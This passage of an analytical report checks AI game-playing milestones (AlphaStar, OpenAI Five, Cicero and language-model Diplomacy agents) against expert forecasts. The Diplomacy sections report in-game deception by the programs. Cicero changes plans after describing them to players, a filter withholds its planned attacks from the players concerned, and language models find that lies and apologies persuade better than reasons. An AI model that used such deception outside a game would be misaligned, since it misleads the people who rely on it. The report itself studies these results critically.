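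AlphaStar's controls gave it some advantages over human players and some disadvantages. It could select any set of its units, wherever they were, and could target places outside the camera's view more accurately than a person. Inside the view it was less accurate than a person, because it chose targets from a fixed grid of points. Its reactions were delayed by about 110 milliseconds of processing and by the wait between observations, which averaged 370 milliseconds. The program set the length of each wait in advance, so it could respond late if something unexpected happened during a long one.

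The cap of 22 actions applied over a five-second window, so the program could still bunch its actions together in a fight. Korzekwa looked through some of the ladder games before DeepMind published the details. The highest peak he found was 380 APM, and it occurred outside combat. If those games were typical, the program no longer produced the bursts that had caused most of the trouble in December.

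TLO was satisfied with the new limits. He wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but that "it doesn't feel superhuman", and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once. By then, however, he was a member of the team and a co-author of the paper, and had helped set the limits. DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), also quotes MaNa, who said the restrictions made for compelling games but added that "as a pro, I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

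Players outside the project found many weaknesses in AlphaStar's play. Lowko, a Dutch streamer in the league just below Grandmaster, beat an account that he later concluded was AlphaStar. The account never assigned units to hotkeys, which good human players always do, and near the end it dropped workers into his base to fight. In other games that players posted, the suspected program walled itself into its own base, crowded its army into narrow passages or stuck with a strategy that was clearly failing.

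In a TL.net thread (franzji, 2019), one user claimed that AlphaStar would repeatedly fall for the same trap and rated it at low to middle Grandmaster level. Another thought DeepMind had exaggerated its results, because AlphaStar had not mastered StarCraft at a professional level as earlier programs had mastered Go and chess. These are the opinions of fans, some of them annoyed. The claim about repeated traps is specific enough to test, though not with anonymous ladder games.

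People sometimes worked out which accounts were AlphaStar's. Because of this, Vinyals and colleagues had to stop the middle round of tests after 50 games, while the program's rating was still rising. They used several accounts for the final round, which protected the measurement but also kept the program from facing opponents who would have known what to try against it.

### BlizzCon and the games against Serral

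AlphaStar played in public again in early November 2019, at Blizzard's fan convention, BlizzCon. Visitors queued to play it and generally lost, according to *Take That, Humans!*, a news item from the following week. This adds little to the ladder results because most convention visitors are not Grandmasters.

Users in the same TL.net thread, citing TLO's Twitter posts, reported that AlphaStar had beaten Joona "Serral" Sotala 4–1. Serral was then one of the best players in the world, and this would be the only known win over a player of that standing.

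The report leaves out most of the important details. One user said that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his own hotkeys, a serious handicap for a player who relies on finger movements practised over years. The users disagreed about which races were played. There is no published account of the program's version, its limits or what Serral stood to gain by winning. Five games is also a small sample, since an evenly matched opponent would win at least four of them about 19% of the time.

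The reported score makes it more likely that AlphaStar could compete with the very best players, but it isn't conclusive. A program with a Zerg ladder rating of 5,835 would not normally win four games out of five against a player well above TLO's level, so AlphaStar was either better than its rating, helped by the conditions, or lucky.

### The 2016 milestone, clause by clause

In their survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI could beat the best human players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. None of AlphaStar's tests met all three conditions.

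| | The best players | At least half the games | Video of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLO and MaNa, December 2018 | No; MaNa came closest | Yes, 10 of 10 | No |
| European ladder, 2019 | Not tested | Not tested against the best | No |
| Serral, November 2019 | Yes | Reportedly, 4 of 5 | No sign of it |

**The best players** is the most important clause for judging the program's skill. DeepMind said MaNa was among the best at one race, but he was not obviously among the best players overall. In the ladder games, the server chose the opponents. Only the games against Serral clearly involved a player of the right standard, and they are the least well documented.

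AlphaStar passed the test of winning at least half the games against MaNa, but it had a speed and a view of the map that no human has. The survey question set no speed limit, so read literally, it doesn't rule out the December result because of AlphaStar's fast clicking, however unfair that was to MaNa. On the ladder, AlphaStar's ratings implied less than an even chance of beating TLO, and a smaller chance against anyone stronger.

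The clearest error is the claim by Zhang and colleagues that AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of the European server "while using video input". Vinyals and colleagues state that the program observed the game through an overview map and a list of units, and they publish a full inventory of what it received. The camera restriction may have caused the confusion, because it limited which units AlphaStar could observe in full, but the program still received a list of units rather than images. Zhang and colleagues also equate the top 0.15% with roughly 1,000 players, but 0.15% of 90,000 is 135.

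They were still right not to count the milestone as met, but they wrongly described AlphaStar as having passed the video test. It had missed on both that test and strength of play.

How much the video clause should count depends on why one cares about the milestone. A program that receives a list of units doesn't need to read a crowded screen. Reading the screen is a different skill from planning a game of StarCraft, and perhaps not the harder one for a machine. Korzekwa wrote in 2019 that people who knew more about machine learning than he did thought it was achievable. A lab could also have used the game to generate as many screen images with matching lists of units as it needed for training. If DeepMind had wanted to satisfy the clause, it might well have done so within the year that the survey's definition of "feasible" allows, but this can't be checked because AlphaStar was never trained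 to play from screen images.

Other groups have built StarCraft II programs since, including SCC, TStarBot-X, DI-star and ROA-Star. None had a recognised win over a top-10 player by the end of November 2023, when the Metaculus question on such a win closed. The question did not require programs to use video input or play under a human-like speed limit. Because it closed then, the comparison excludes later programs, including any that use language models.

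Korzekwa had asked 20 friends, colleagues and online acquaintances a stricter version of the question in early 2019, just after the matches with TLO and MaNa. He asked when a program would be clearly better than the best players while using only the picture on the screen and acting and reacting at human speed. The median answer was two years, or early 2021. When he weighted the answers by people's knowledge of StarCraft and AI, the average was a little under four years, or about the end of 2022. Both dates were too early. AlphaStar itself had not especially surprised the same people. Eight said they had expected it at about that time, seven had expected it later and one sooner, though they answered after they knew the result.

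## Dota 2: professional matches under restricted rules and open public play

OpenAI Five beat Team OG, the Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in a restricted version of the game. OpenAI then let anyone play against OpenAI Five online for four days, which gave people far more chances to find its weaknesses than AlphaStar's opponents had.

### What the five networks received and how they earned rewards

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five received new data and chose an action on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. The data covered up to 189 units (heroes, buildings and minor creatures), including each one's position, its recent health and what it was attacking. When an enemy hero disappeared into the fog of war, the program kept receiving that hero's last visible data.

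Only a few inputs differed among the five copies of the network, including each unit's distance from the copy's own hero, the terrain around that hero, and the copy's previous action.

Each hero earned 5 points for winning and 0.006 for each piece of gold, and lost 1 point for dying. Berner and colleagues subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so that anything that helped one side hurt the other. They also shrank all rewards except the one for winning by 40% for every ten minutes of play. Heroes become so powerful late in a game that late rewards would otherwise have outweighed early ones.

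With five heroes on a team, it is hard to know whose actions deserve the credit. Berner and colleagues controlled this with a number they called "team spirit", written τ:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × its own points + τ × the team's average points

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing, so the team's average is 2.

| Team spirit (τ) | Reward for the hero who earned the points | Reward for each teammate |
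|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

With τ at 1, the heroes learn to play for the team, but each receives rewards for things it did not contribute to. Low values worked better early in training, when the heroes still had to learn basic fighting. Berner and colleagues therefore raised τ from 0.3 to 1 as training went on.

In June 2018, OpenAI wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed that games as long as Dota 2 would require fundamentally new methods. OpenAI instead ran an existing learning algorithm on a much larger scale. Its statement is useful evidence of what people in the field expected, since the 2016 survey did not ask about Dota 2, and it suggests they were pessimistic. But OpenAI wrote it after the program had started beating amateur teams, and it gives no date by which anyone had expected success.

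### Ten months of training on a changing game

The version that played the world champions had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. The one-against-one program of 2017 had used 8, and the version in the August 2018 Benchmark exhibition had used 35, according to OpenAI (2018). These figures exclude the machines that ran the practice games, and Berner and colleagues estimate that the computing they counted for OpenAI Five was only about 30% of the cost. By April 2019, OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself, according to OpenAI (2019).

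During those ten months, the game's publisher, Valve, kept changing the rules, and OpenAI kept adding items and inputs. To avoid restarting training each time, the team altered the trained network in a process it called "surgery". For example, one part of the network might compute 2a − b from two inputs. To add a third input, c, for the time until a monster reappears, the team would change the formula to 2a − b + 0c, which gives the same answer as before. Further training would then change the zero if c turned out to be useful.

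The team performed more than twenty of these operations. It switched to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before the match against the champions.

Surgery saved time but left OpenAI Five weaker than it could have been. After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game. This took two months and about a fifth of the computing used to train OpenAI Five, and the new network won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues list no matches between the new network and people.

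### From Dendi to the world champions

The table gives the main matches. Those from June 2018 to the final against OG come from the list that Berner and colleagues published. In a draft, the two teams take turns picking heroes, while in a mirror match both teams use the same heroes.

| Date | Opponent | Program's result | Heroes | Couriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Dendi | Won | One on each side | – |
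| June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Mirror match, no invisibility | Several |
| 5 August 2018 | Former professionals and commentators (the Benchmark) | 2–1 | Two drafts; audience chose for the program in the third game | Several |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 | Drafted | Several |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars (The International) | 0–2 | Set in advance | One |
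| October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 | Two set in advance, one draft | One |
| January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 | Mixed, including two mirror matches | One |
| February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 | Drafted | One |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Drafted from 17 heroes | One |

The program that beat Dendi reacted in 67 milliseconds, much faster than a person can. OpenAI later acknowledged that people could exploit the program with clever strategies.

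At the Benchmark, the program's success depended heavily on which heroes it had. After heroes were drafted for the first game, it estimated its chance of winning at 95%, although human observers thought the line-ups were about even. It won in under 22 minutes. For the third game, the audience deliberately gave it a bad line-up. It estimated its chance at 2.9% before play began, and it lost.

Four days later, OpenAI Five lost a private match to Team Secret, a professional team. Metaculus forecasters could see the public Benchmark result but probably didn't know about this loss, which may explain much of their overconfidence about The International.

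In mid-August, only a few days before The International, OpenAI switched to the normal single courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. Until then, each hero had its own courier, which the enemy could not kill. These couriers kept bringing healing items, so the program's heroes could go on attacking when players in a normal game would have had to retreat. Many observers thought this made the games look unlike real Dota. OpenAI did not believe that the switch caused the program's two losses at The International. The program's earlier private loss to Team Secret, with the extra couriers still in place, suggests that OpenAI was right and that the stronger opponents mattered more.

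The lengths of OpenAI Five's games suggest that its early versions were weak in long games. Up to the end of August 2018, every listed game it won took less than 32 minutes, and every one it lost took more than 35. Berner and colleagues say that early versions relied on large group fights and could not recover if the other team avoided them and the program fell behind. The Wire's *DotA Redux AI Played Complex Video Game Against Human Pros and Lost* also noted that its heroes seemed reluctant to split up, which a team has to do to hold a large map. The program had apparently overcome much of this weakness by October, since two of its wins over Team Lithium took more than 48 minutes.

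OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams from October 2018 to April 2019. Its two wins against OG are weak evidence by themselves that it was stronger than the professionals it played, because a team with an even chance in each game would win both a quarter of the time. Such a team would win 12 in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts, so the full record is much better evidence, even though the games did not all follow the same rules and the program kept improving.

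OpenAI Five first beat a professional team in a full match about six weeks after The International 2018, but its first such win in public came in April 2019.

### Which restrictions favoured the machine

In June 2018, the program played without wards, which reveal hidden areas of the map, or Roshan, a powerful monster that teams kill for a reward. Both are central to the professional game, and OpenAI had added them by The International.

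The limited hero pool probably gave OpenAI Five its largest remaining advantage, because the program had spent all its practice on that small part of the game. Professionals spend years learning how more than 100 heroes work together and against each other, and most of that knowledge was useless in these matches.

The small pool also made the draft much easier for a computer. Seventeen heroes can form 4,900,896 pairings of two teams, whereas all 117 heroes could form about 22 quadrillion. OpenAI could therefore calculate the program's estimated chance of winning with every pairing, and the program could pick heroes assuming its opponents would always make the best reply. In the first game against OG, the program's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. These estimates came from games the program played against itself, so they may not have been accurate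 for human opponents, but they suggest that OG was at a disadvantage before play began.

OpenAI's evidence on how hard it would have been to add heroes is mixed. In small experiments, a program with 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than one with 17. Berner and colleagues infer that a program could have reached a similar level with the larger pool in about 20% more training time. But those experiments covered only early training, when the programs were still far below professional level. When OpenAI tried to expand the pool to as many as 25 heroes before the final, after several weeks the program played the new heroes at only about the 95th percentile of players. It was still improving, but too slowly to be ready in time.

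The failed attempt seems more relevant because it concerned the level of skill that mattered, but it doesn't show that the full game was out of reach. OpenAI suggested several possible causes of the failure, such as too small a network or too little training time, and stopped before finding out which was right.

The banned items let a player control several units at once. The ban applied to both sides, but only the professionals had learned to use these items. OpenAI left them out to avoid extra engineering work. It is hard to say who would have gained if OpenAI had included them and trained the program to use them, because a computer might well have become very good at controlling several units.

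Hand-written rules probably limited the program's strength. They controlled the courier and determined which items and abilities each hero acquired, mostly in a fixed order. A good human player adapts these choices to the opponent. Berner and colleagues thought the program could have become stronger by learning to make these decisions itself.

OpenAI Five's advantage in reaction time shrank. It reacted in 80 milliseconds on average in June 2018, but the final version took between 167 and 267 milliseconds. People take about 250 milliseconds in simple laboratory tests and probably longer in a real game. In June 2018 the program performed about 150 to 170 actions per minute, which is not especially fast, and each of its networks controlled only one hero.

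**Direct access to game data** remained an advantage to the end. The program did not have to search for information, and its five copies did not have to tell one another what they had seen, as human teammates do. Berner and colleagues do not believe this biased the comparison much, but, unlike DeepMind with AlphaStar, they did not test it by making the program use a camera.

Earlier versions may have had a less defensible advantage. OpenAI removed "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, according to its list of changes. Berner and colleagues do not explain what these were, but the program presumably still had them when it won the Benchmark.

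### Four days of public play

The day after the OG match, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) wrote that he fully expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, a trick the program would struggle with. He also thought there was a chance that the program was too good. OpenAI set up the public event, Arena, to find out whether people could reliably beat it.

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. The teams abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, sometimes as soon as they saw which heroes each side had, and perhaps in a few cases for technical reasons. OpenAI Five won 99% of the games that teams did not abandon.

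Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. One of them won ten, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 won 32, so at least 24 of them won only once. Engadget also reports that three other teams won three games in a row. That doesn't quite fit, because it would leave only 23 wins for the remaining 25 teams. Players may have moved between teams. Twenty-nine full teams would have 145 players if nobody played for more than one, but GamesBeat counts only 115 who beat the program.

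These players had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, compared with the roughly 5,500 that OpenAI had given as the 99th percentile the year before. The first team to win was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. Alpha Red took 45 minutes to win, and some people accused the team of cheating.

Berner and colleagues do not describe the tactics of the teams that won repeatedly. Surviving the program's early attacks and prolonging the game had worked in 2018. The length of Alpha Red's win fits that approach, but one game is weak evidence. The team with ten wins had probably found something that worked rather than been lucky, since even an excellent team with a one-in-ten chance in each game would need about 100 games to win ten.

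The 99.4% figure is weak evidence of whether the best teams could have done the same. Most Arena teams were not professional, and they played an average of just over two games each, hardly enough to study the program. OG also played only two games, in which it tried to exploit the program's weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. Letting a professional team practice against the program for a few weeks would have made for a much better test. But OpenAI had already announced that it was retiring the program from competition, as The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) reported.

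Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, complain that matches like these produce few results that researchers can interpret, because extensive tests cost too much and usually only one such system exists. Their complaint is fair, although Arena provided far more data than most exhibitions.

Berner and colleagues describe OpenAI Five's performance as superhuman. For the restricted game, this is reasonable if it means that the program can beat the best teams when they first play against it, but there is less support for the claim that it would keep winning after those teams had practised against it. Nobody has shown superhuman performance in the full game of 117 heroes.

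### The Grok 5 challenge

In November 2025, Elon Musk challenged T1, the reigning League of Legends world champions, to a 2026 match against Grok 5, a model from his company xAI. The match would answer some of the objections to OpenAI Five. Like Dota 2, League of Legends is played by two teams of five, each of which sees only part of the map. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, Grok would have to watch the game through a camera pointed at a monitor and could not react or click faster than a professional.

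T1 accepted, and its star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December 2025 that he believed his team would win. Nobody had confirmed a date by April 2026, and the match does not appear to have taken place by early October. The conditions would be stricter than any OpenAI Five faced, because the program would have no direct access to game data and no advantage in speed. Musk was promoting a product and Faker was defending his team, so their confidence is weak evidence of how soon a program could win under those conditions.

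## Diplomacy: anonymous play in an online league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league against people who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. AlphaStar's ladder games were similarly anonymous, but Cicero had to learn differently because it needed to cooperate with people.

### Why self-play fails with human partners

The guarantee that self-play offers in heads-up poker doesn't hold when players need each other's help. A program that trains only with copies of itself settles on its own conventions, though many others might work equally well among the copies. For example, it might learn to offer an alliance by moving a fleet next to a neighbour's port. Another copy would respond by helping, but a person would expect an attack and look for allies against the program.

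Meta's researchers had already seen this happen with DORA, a program that learned the version of Diplomacy without messages, using no data from human games. It was superhuman at a two-player version, but in a tournament of the seven-player game it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Its average score was 13%, slightly below the 14.3% (one-seventh) that seven equal players would average. More training would probably not have fixed this, since DORA's moves became less like human moves as it trained.

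Messages make the problem worse. Programs that talk only to one another have no reason to end up speaking English.

Cicero needed human games to learn what its partners would expect, while AlphaStar started from human games mainly because it could hardly find good strategies without them.

### Planning that stays near human behaviour

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta built Cicero. The researchers had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, 40,408 of which included messages, and used them to train a model to predict what a person would do in a given position after a given conversation.

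A model trained only to imitate human players was easy to exploit. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes an example in which the model, playing England, gives a 94% chance to shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England has not agreed to this, and the model now gives Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, people rarely send such thanks unless there is a deal, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as a sign of its own next move.

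Cicero therefore adjusted the imitation model's predictions with an algorithm called piKL. For each player, piKL starts with the probabilities from the imitation model, known as the "anchor", and shifts them towards actions that would earn that player a better result:

new probability ∝ anchor probability × exp(value ÷ λ)

The value is the player's expected score after the action, and λ (lambda) sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. For example, the anchor might give England an 80% chance of withdrawing and a 20% chance of attacking, but attacking would raise England's expected score by two percentage points (0.02).

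| λ | Withdraw | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.003 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The larger λ is, the more the program's predictions favor what people usually do over what would benefit them most. An action's value also depends on what the other players do, so piKL repeats the calculation many times, using its latest predictions for everyone else, and averages the results.

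When Cicero chose its own orders, it used a λ of 0.003, smaller than the λ it used to predict other players. In the example, it would pick the less common action if that action was worth just 0.4 percentage points more. This let Cicero depart further from human habits than it expected other players to.

Self-play still helped estimate these values, as long as piKL kept the copies close to human play throughout. Without this self-play training, Cicero's average score against six programs that only imitated people fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

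### One turn with England

In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero was playing France and fighting England, though both sides would have gained by stopping. Cicero offered a truce, and its plan depended on England's reply.

If England agrees and asks France's fleet to return to the North Atlantic, Cicero, playing France, predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will leave the English Channel. Cicero then withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90%, sends its fleet against Edinburgh and leaves its armies where they can defend.

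The third reply is a trap in which England agrees only if French armies leave Kiel and Holland. Cicero calculates that this would leave it too exposed, so it withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies on the coast. It predicts what people usually do after sending such a message, then allows for what they could gain by doing something else, without ever classifying a message as honest or dishonest.

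Cicero wrote its messages from an "intent", a list of moves for itself and for the player it was writing to. Its own moves in the list were the ones it planned to make that turn. For the other player, it chose the move that would help Cicero most among those the player was reasonably likely to make. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then turned the intent into English. If the plan was to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, the message might be "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

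Experts rated messages written for 126 game situations. They judged that 93% of Cicero's messages fitted its plan, compared with 76% of those from a language model that received neither the plan nor the board position. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages as notably better than an average human's, compared with 21% for the other model.

These ratings came before filtering. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real messages from corrupted ones, together rejected about 53% of Cicero's drafts in live games. Another filter blocked messages that would hurt Cicero's own plan, such as telling a neighbour about a coming attack. Some mistakes still got through. In one test game, Cicero asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move, and the researcher playing Italy had to point out that Cicero had suggested it.

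Cicero's messages were honest in a limited sense. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could accurately describe its plan to one player and then change it after receiving a message from another.

### Forty games and how the league scored them

Each game ended after eight game years, or earlier if a player controlled 18 supply centres and so took 100% of the score. Most games end without such a win. In those games, each player's score was the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squares. The table gives a made-up final position.

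| Centres | Centres squared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 53.3% |
| 8 | 64 | 23.7% |
| 6 | 36 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 9 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

The leader holds 35% of the centres but gets more than half the score, so players score more by pulling ahead than by sharing the board evenly.

Cicero averaged 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Meta described this as "more than double the average score of the human players", which makes the margin look a little larger than it was. The seven players' scores in a game add up to 100%, so a high score for Cicero lowers the average of the other six. Cicero scored 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player would get, which is a better comparison.

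Luck could also have considerably affected Cicero's average over 40 games. In Meta's tournament without messages, a program's average score over 50 games had a standard error of about four percentage points. If scores varied as much in the league, the standard error for Cicero's 40 games would be about 4.5 points, putting its average roughly two and a half standard errors above an equal share. Cicero was very probably better than the average league player, but its long-run average could be anywhere from about 17% to 35%.

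The supplementary materials list the score of everyone who played in these games, and Cicero ranked tenth of 83. Six of the nine people above it had played only once, and anyone can have one very good game. Among the 46 participants who played more than once, Cicero ranked fourth, which puts it in the top 10%. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it ranked second. The person in first place averaged 35% over 11 games, all of which included Cicero. This player is the closest thing in the data to a strong regular opponent, though their lead over Cicero could easily be luck.

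Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league. The win is weaker evidence than it sounds because the ranking used each participant's best three games, which favored those who played more, and only six participants played five or more.

### What the league could not test

The 82 opponents varied widely in strength. Thirty-seven played Cicero only once, and 14 finished with an average score of zero. Meta did not arrange any games against a field of champions, so the league results can't show how Cicero would do against six of the world's best players.

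Negotiation lasted five minutes per turn, and a person might have to talk to six others in that time. Cicero could talk to all of them at once because Meta gave each conversation its own machine, and it usually took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short turns also hid Cicero's mistakes, since people make careless errors under time pressure too. They expect longer turns to be harder for a program because players then negotiate in more detail.

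Sending many messages may itself have helped Cicero. In simulated games against six programs trained to imitate human players, its average score rose from 32% to 50% when it sent about four times as many messages. People are surely harder to influence this way than these programs, which had learned from human games that frequent friendly messages go with friendly behaviour. Against six copies of Cicero, the extra messages made almost no difference.

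The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell players that a program was in their game. In earlier experiments where players could not send messages, some people had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it. Six players can gang up on one in Diplomacy, so secrecy was the only way to measure Cicero's skill without that reaction. The league therefore provides no evidence of how well Cicero would do once people knew about it. One player voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts, but only after a game.

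Game records suggest that conversation helped Cicero, though less than it helped human players. Cicero took part in 2.6 successfully coordinated support moves per game, in which one player backs another's advance and the advance takes place. The orders it had planned before talking would have produced 2.1, and human players took part in 3.5.

Meta claimed "human-level" play for Cicero, and its league results support that. Others made stronger claims. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes Cicero's strategy as "super-human" and quotes an editor at *Science*, which published the Cicero paper, as saying that AI had "mastered" Diplomacy.

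### Diplodocus, the program without messages

Meta's researchers had stronger evidence of skill at tactics alone. Diplodocus, their program for no-press Diplomacy, used a version of piKL that assumes some people follow human habits more closely than others. They entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 people, DORA and one other program. Each program played 50 games, always against six humans. The table gives some of the results, with standard errors.

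| Participant | Games | Average score | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Human | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| Human | 57 | 22% ± 3% | 5 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The players knew that every game included a program, though not which player it was, so this was a harder test than Cicero's league. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. But the organisers paid players by the hour to discourage collusion, which also gave the players less reason to try hard, and a contractor ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

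The paper's title claims mastery, but according to its text, the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus beats the best human players. This caution is correct, because a two-point lead over the second-placed human is well within the margin of error.

The tournament paper also shows that a program can reach a high percentile and still be much weaker than other programs. The program by Gray and colleagues, which had ranked in the top 2% on a popular website in 2020, averaged 7% in games among a mixed group of programs, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%.

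In Meta's simulations of the full game, Diplodocus-High, a tactically strong program that sent no messages, scored only 11.3% against six imitation programs that did. That was less than an equal share, while Cicero scored 32.0%. The imitation programs were too easily swayed by friendly messages, so conversation probably helps less against people than this gap suggests.

### Strong tactics, weaker persuasion

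*More Victories, Less Cooperation* tested Cicero's negotiating separately from its tactics. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums for 24 games with ten-minute turns and paid them at least $70 per game. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero played the other positions. The players knew that some of the participants were programs. Before each round of messages they entered their planned moves, and they marked every message they sent or received as truthful or not.

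Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it filled 99 of the 168 places. If every place had been equally likely to win, copies of Cicero would have been expected to win about 14 games, and would have had only about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Copies of the same program may also be able to predict one another more easily than people can, an advantage Cicero did not have in the league.

Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than the humans did with each of the seven countries, but the gap ranged from 7.9 against 1.0 for Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 for Italy. With only 69 human places spread over seven countries, the averages for individual countries are not very reliable.

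To measure persuasion, the researchers compared each player's planned moves with their final orders. A suggestion succeeded if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. A broken commitment was a move that someone promised and did not make.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
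| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people, even though both made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. The figures for broken commitments are much less reliable, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real. The software also missed vaguer deceptions, such as a false offer of alliance.

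The players suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for messages from other humans, although it seems to have broken its promises less often than they did. They also said that about 5% of their own messages to Cicero were lies, compared with 2% of their messages to one another.

Cicero may also have persuaded people poorly because they thought its advice came from a machine and ignored it, however good its arguments were. The researchers reported that humans could reliably identify Cicero, with an F-score (a measure that penalises both missed programs and humans mistaken for programs) of 0.81 by the end of a game. But roughly two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero. If the F-score measures success at finding the programs, someone who guessed that every opponent was a program would also have scored about 0.8. The difference in how often people lied is better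 evidence that they treated Cicero differently. Testing players who didn't know about the programs would separate the effect of bad arguments from that of distrust, but those players could not have been asked who was human.

The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, with three copies able to send messages in each game. Full English gave them no clear advantage over random messages taken from old games, while playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 extra supply centres. This shows that Cicero's messages hardly affected other copies of Cicero, which were hard to persuade anyway, but not that conversation is useless against people. In Meta's simulations, a Cicero that neither sent messages nor took account of them scored 10.5% against six normal copies, below the 14.3% expected of an equal player.

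Cicero was weak at deception partly because Meta designed it to write messages that matched its plans. This weakness may not have led to many losses, but a program that relies mostly on tactics could have much more trouble beating the best human players, who are also skilled negotiators, than beating the average league player.

### Language models since Cicero

Meta built Cicero specifically for Diplomacy, using a separate planning system and millions of human messages. Later researchers have tried to use much less game-specific engineering and data. *DipLLM* (2025) adapts a language model to Diplomacy with a relatively small amount of extra training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues used general-purpose models with no extra training. They gave each model a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary, and let it negotiate and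 choose its own orders.

In their benchmark, each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model. Larger models generally did better, with OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2 at the top. But the game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, a serious handicap in a game where one missing support order can lose a province.

The small models were also very passive. Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time. More aggressive instructions cut this to 24%, and similar instructions raised Devstral-Small's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine. The original play can't have been very good if a change of wording made that much difference.

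Negotiation may even have hurt the best model, o3. Without messages, it clearly outscored Kimi-K2, but with messages the two were about equal. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. With only 20 games per model, this is still a guess, though one worth testing.

Another experiment tested persuasion by having a model play Turkey when every other country regarded it as an enemy. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. Mistral-Small played all the other countries, so the result may reflect only what works on that model.

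The models in this benchmark played against other models rather than people, so their scores can't be compared with Cicero's 25.8% and don't show whether a general-purpose model could compete in the same league.

A convincing test of superhuman play would put one program at a time against six leading players, over many games, with longer turns and a chance to study the program beforehand. None of these studies did that. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* mentions that Cicero also won against top players, but it pools the results for all human participants, from games that included several copies of Cicero. Metaculus forecasters still considered superhuman play a future event, with a median date of May 2027.

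## How large the forecasting errors were under different standards

Levermore (2023), of Rethink Priorities, wrote that the researchers surveyed in 2016 "did a fairly good job of forecasting". By his count, AI had met 10 of the survey's 32 milestones by February 2023, while the forecasts had implied about 9. The ten included poker but not StarCraft. He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have earned. He judged that AI had progressed faster than predicted at writing text and code, and more slowly at playing games and at robotics.

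### Two scorings of the 2016 survey

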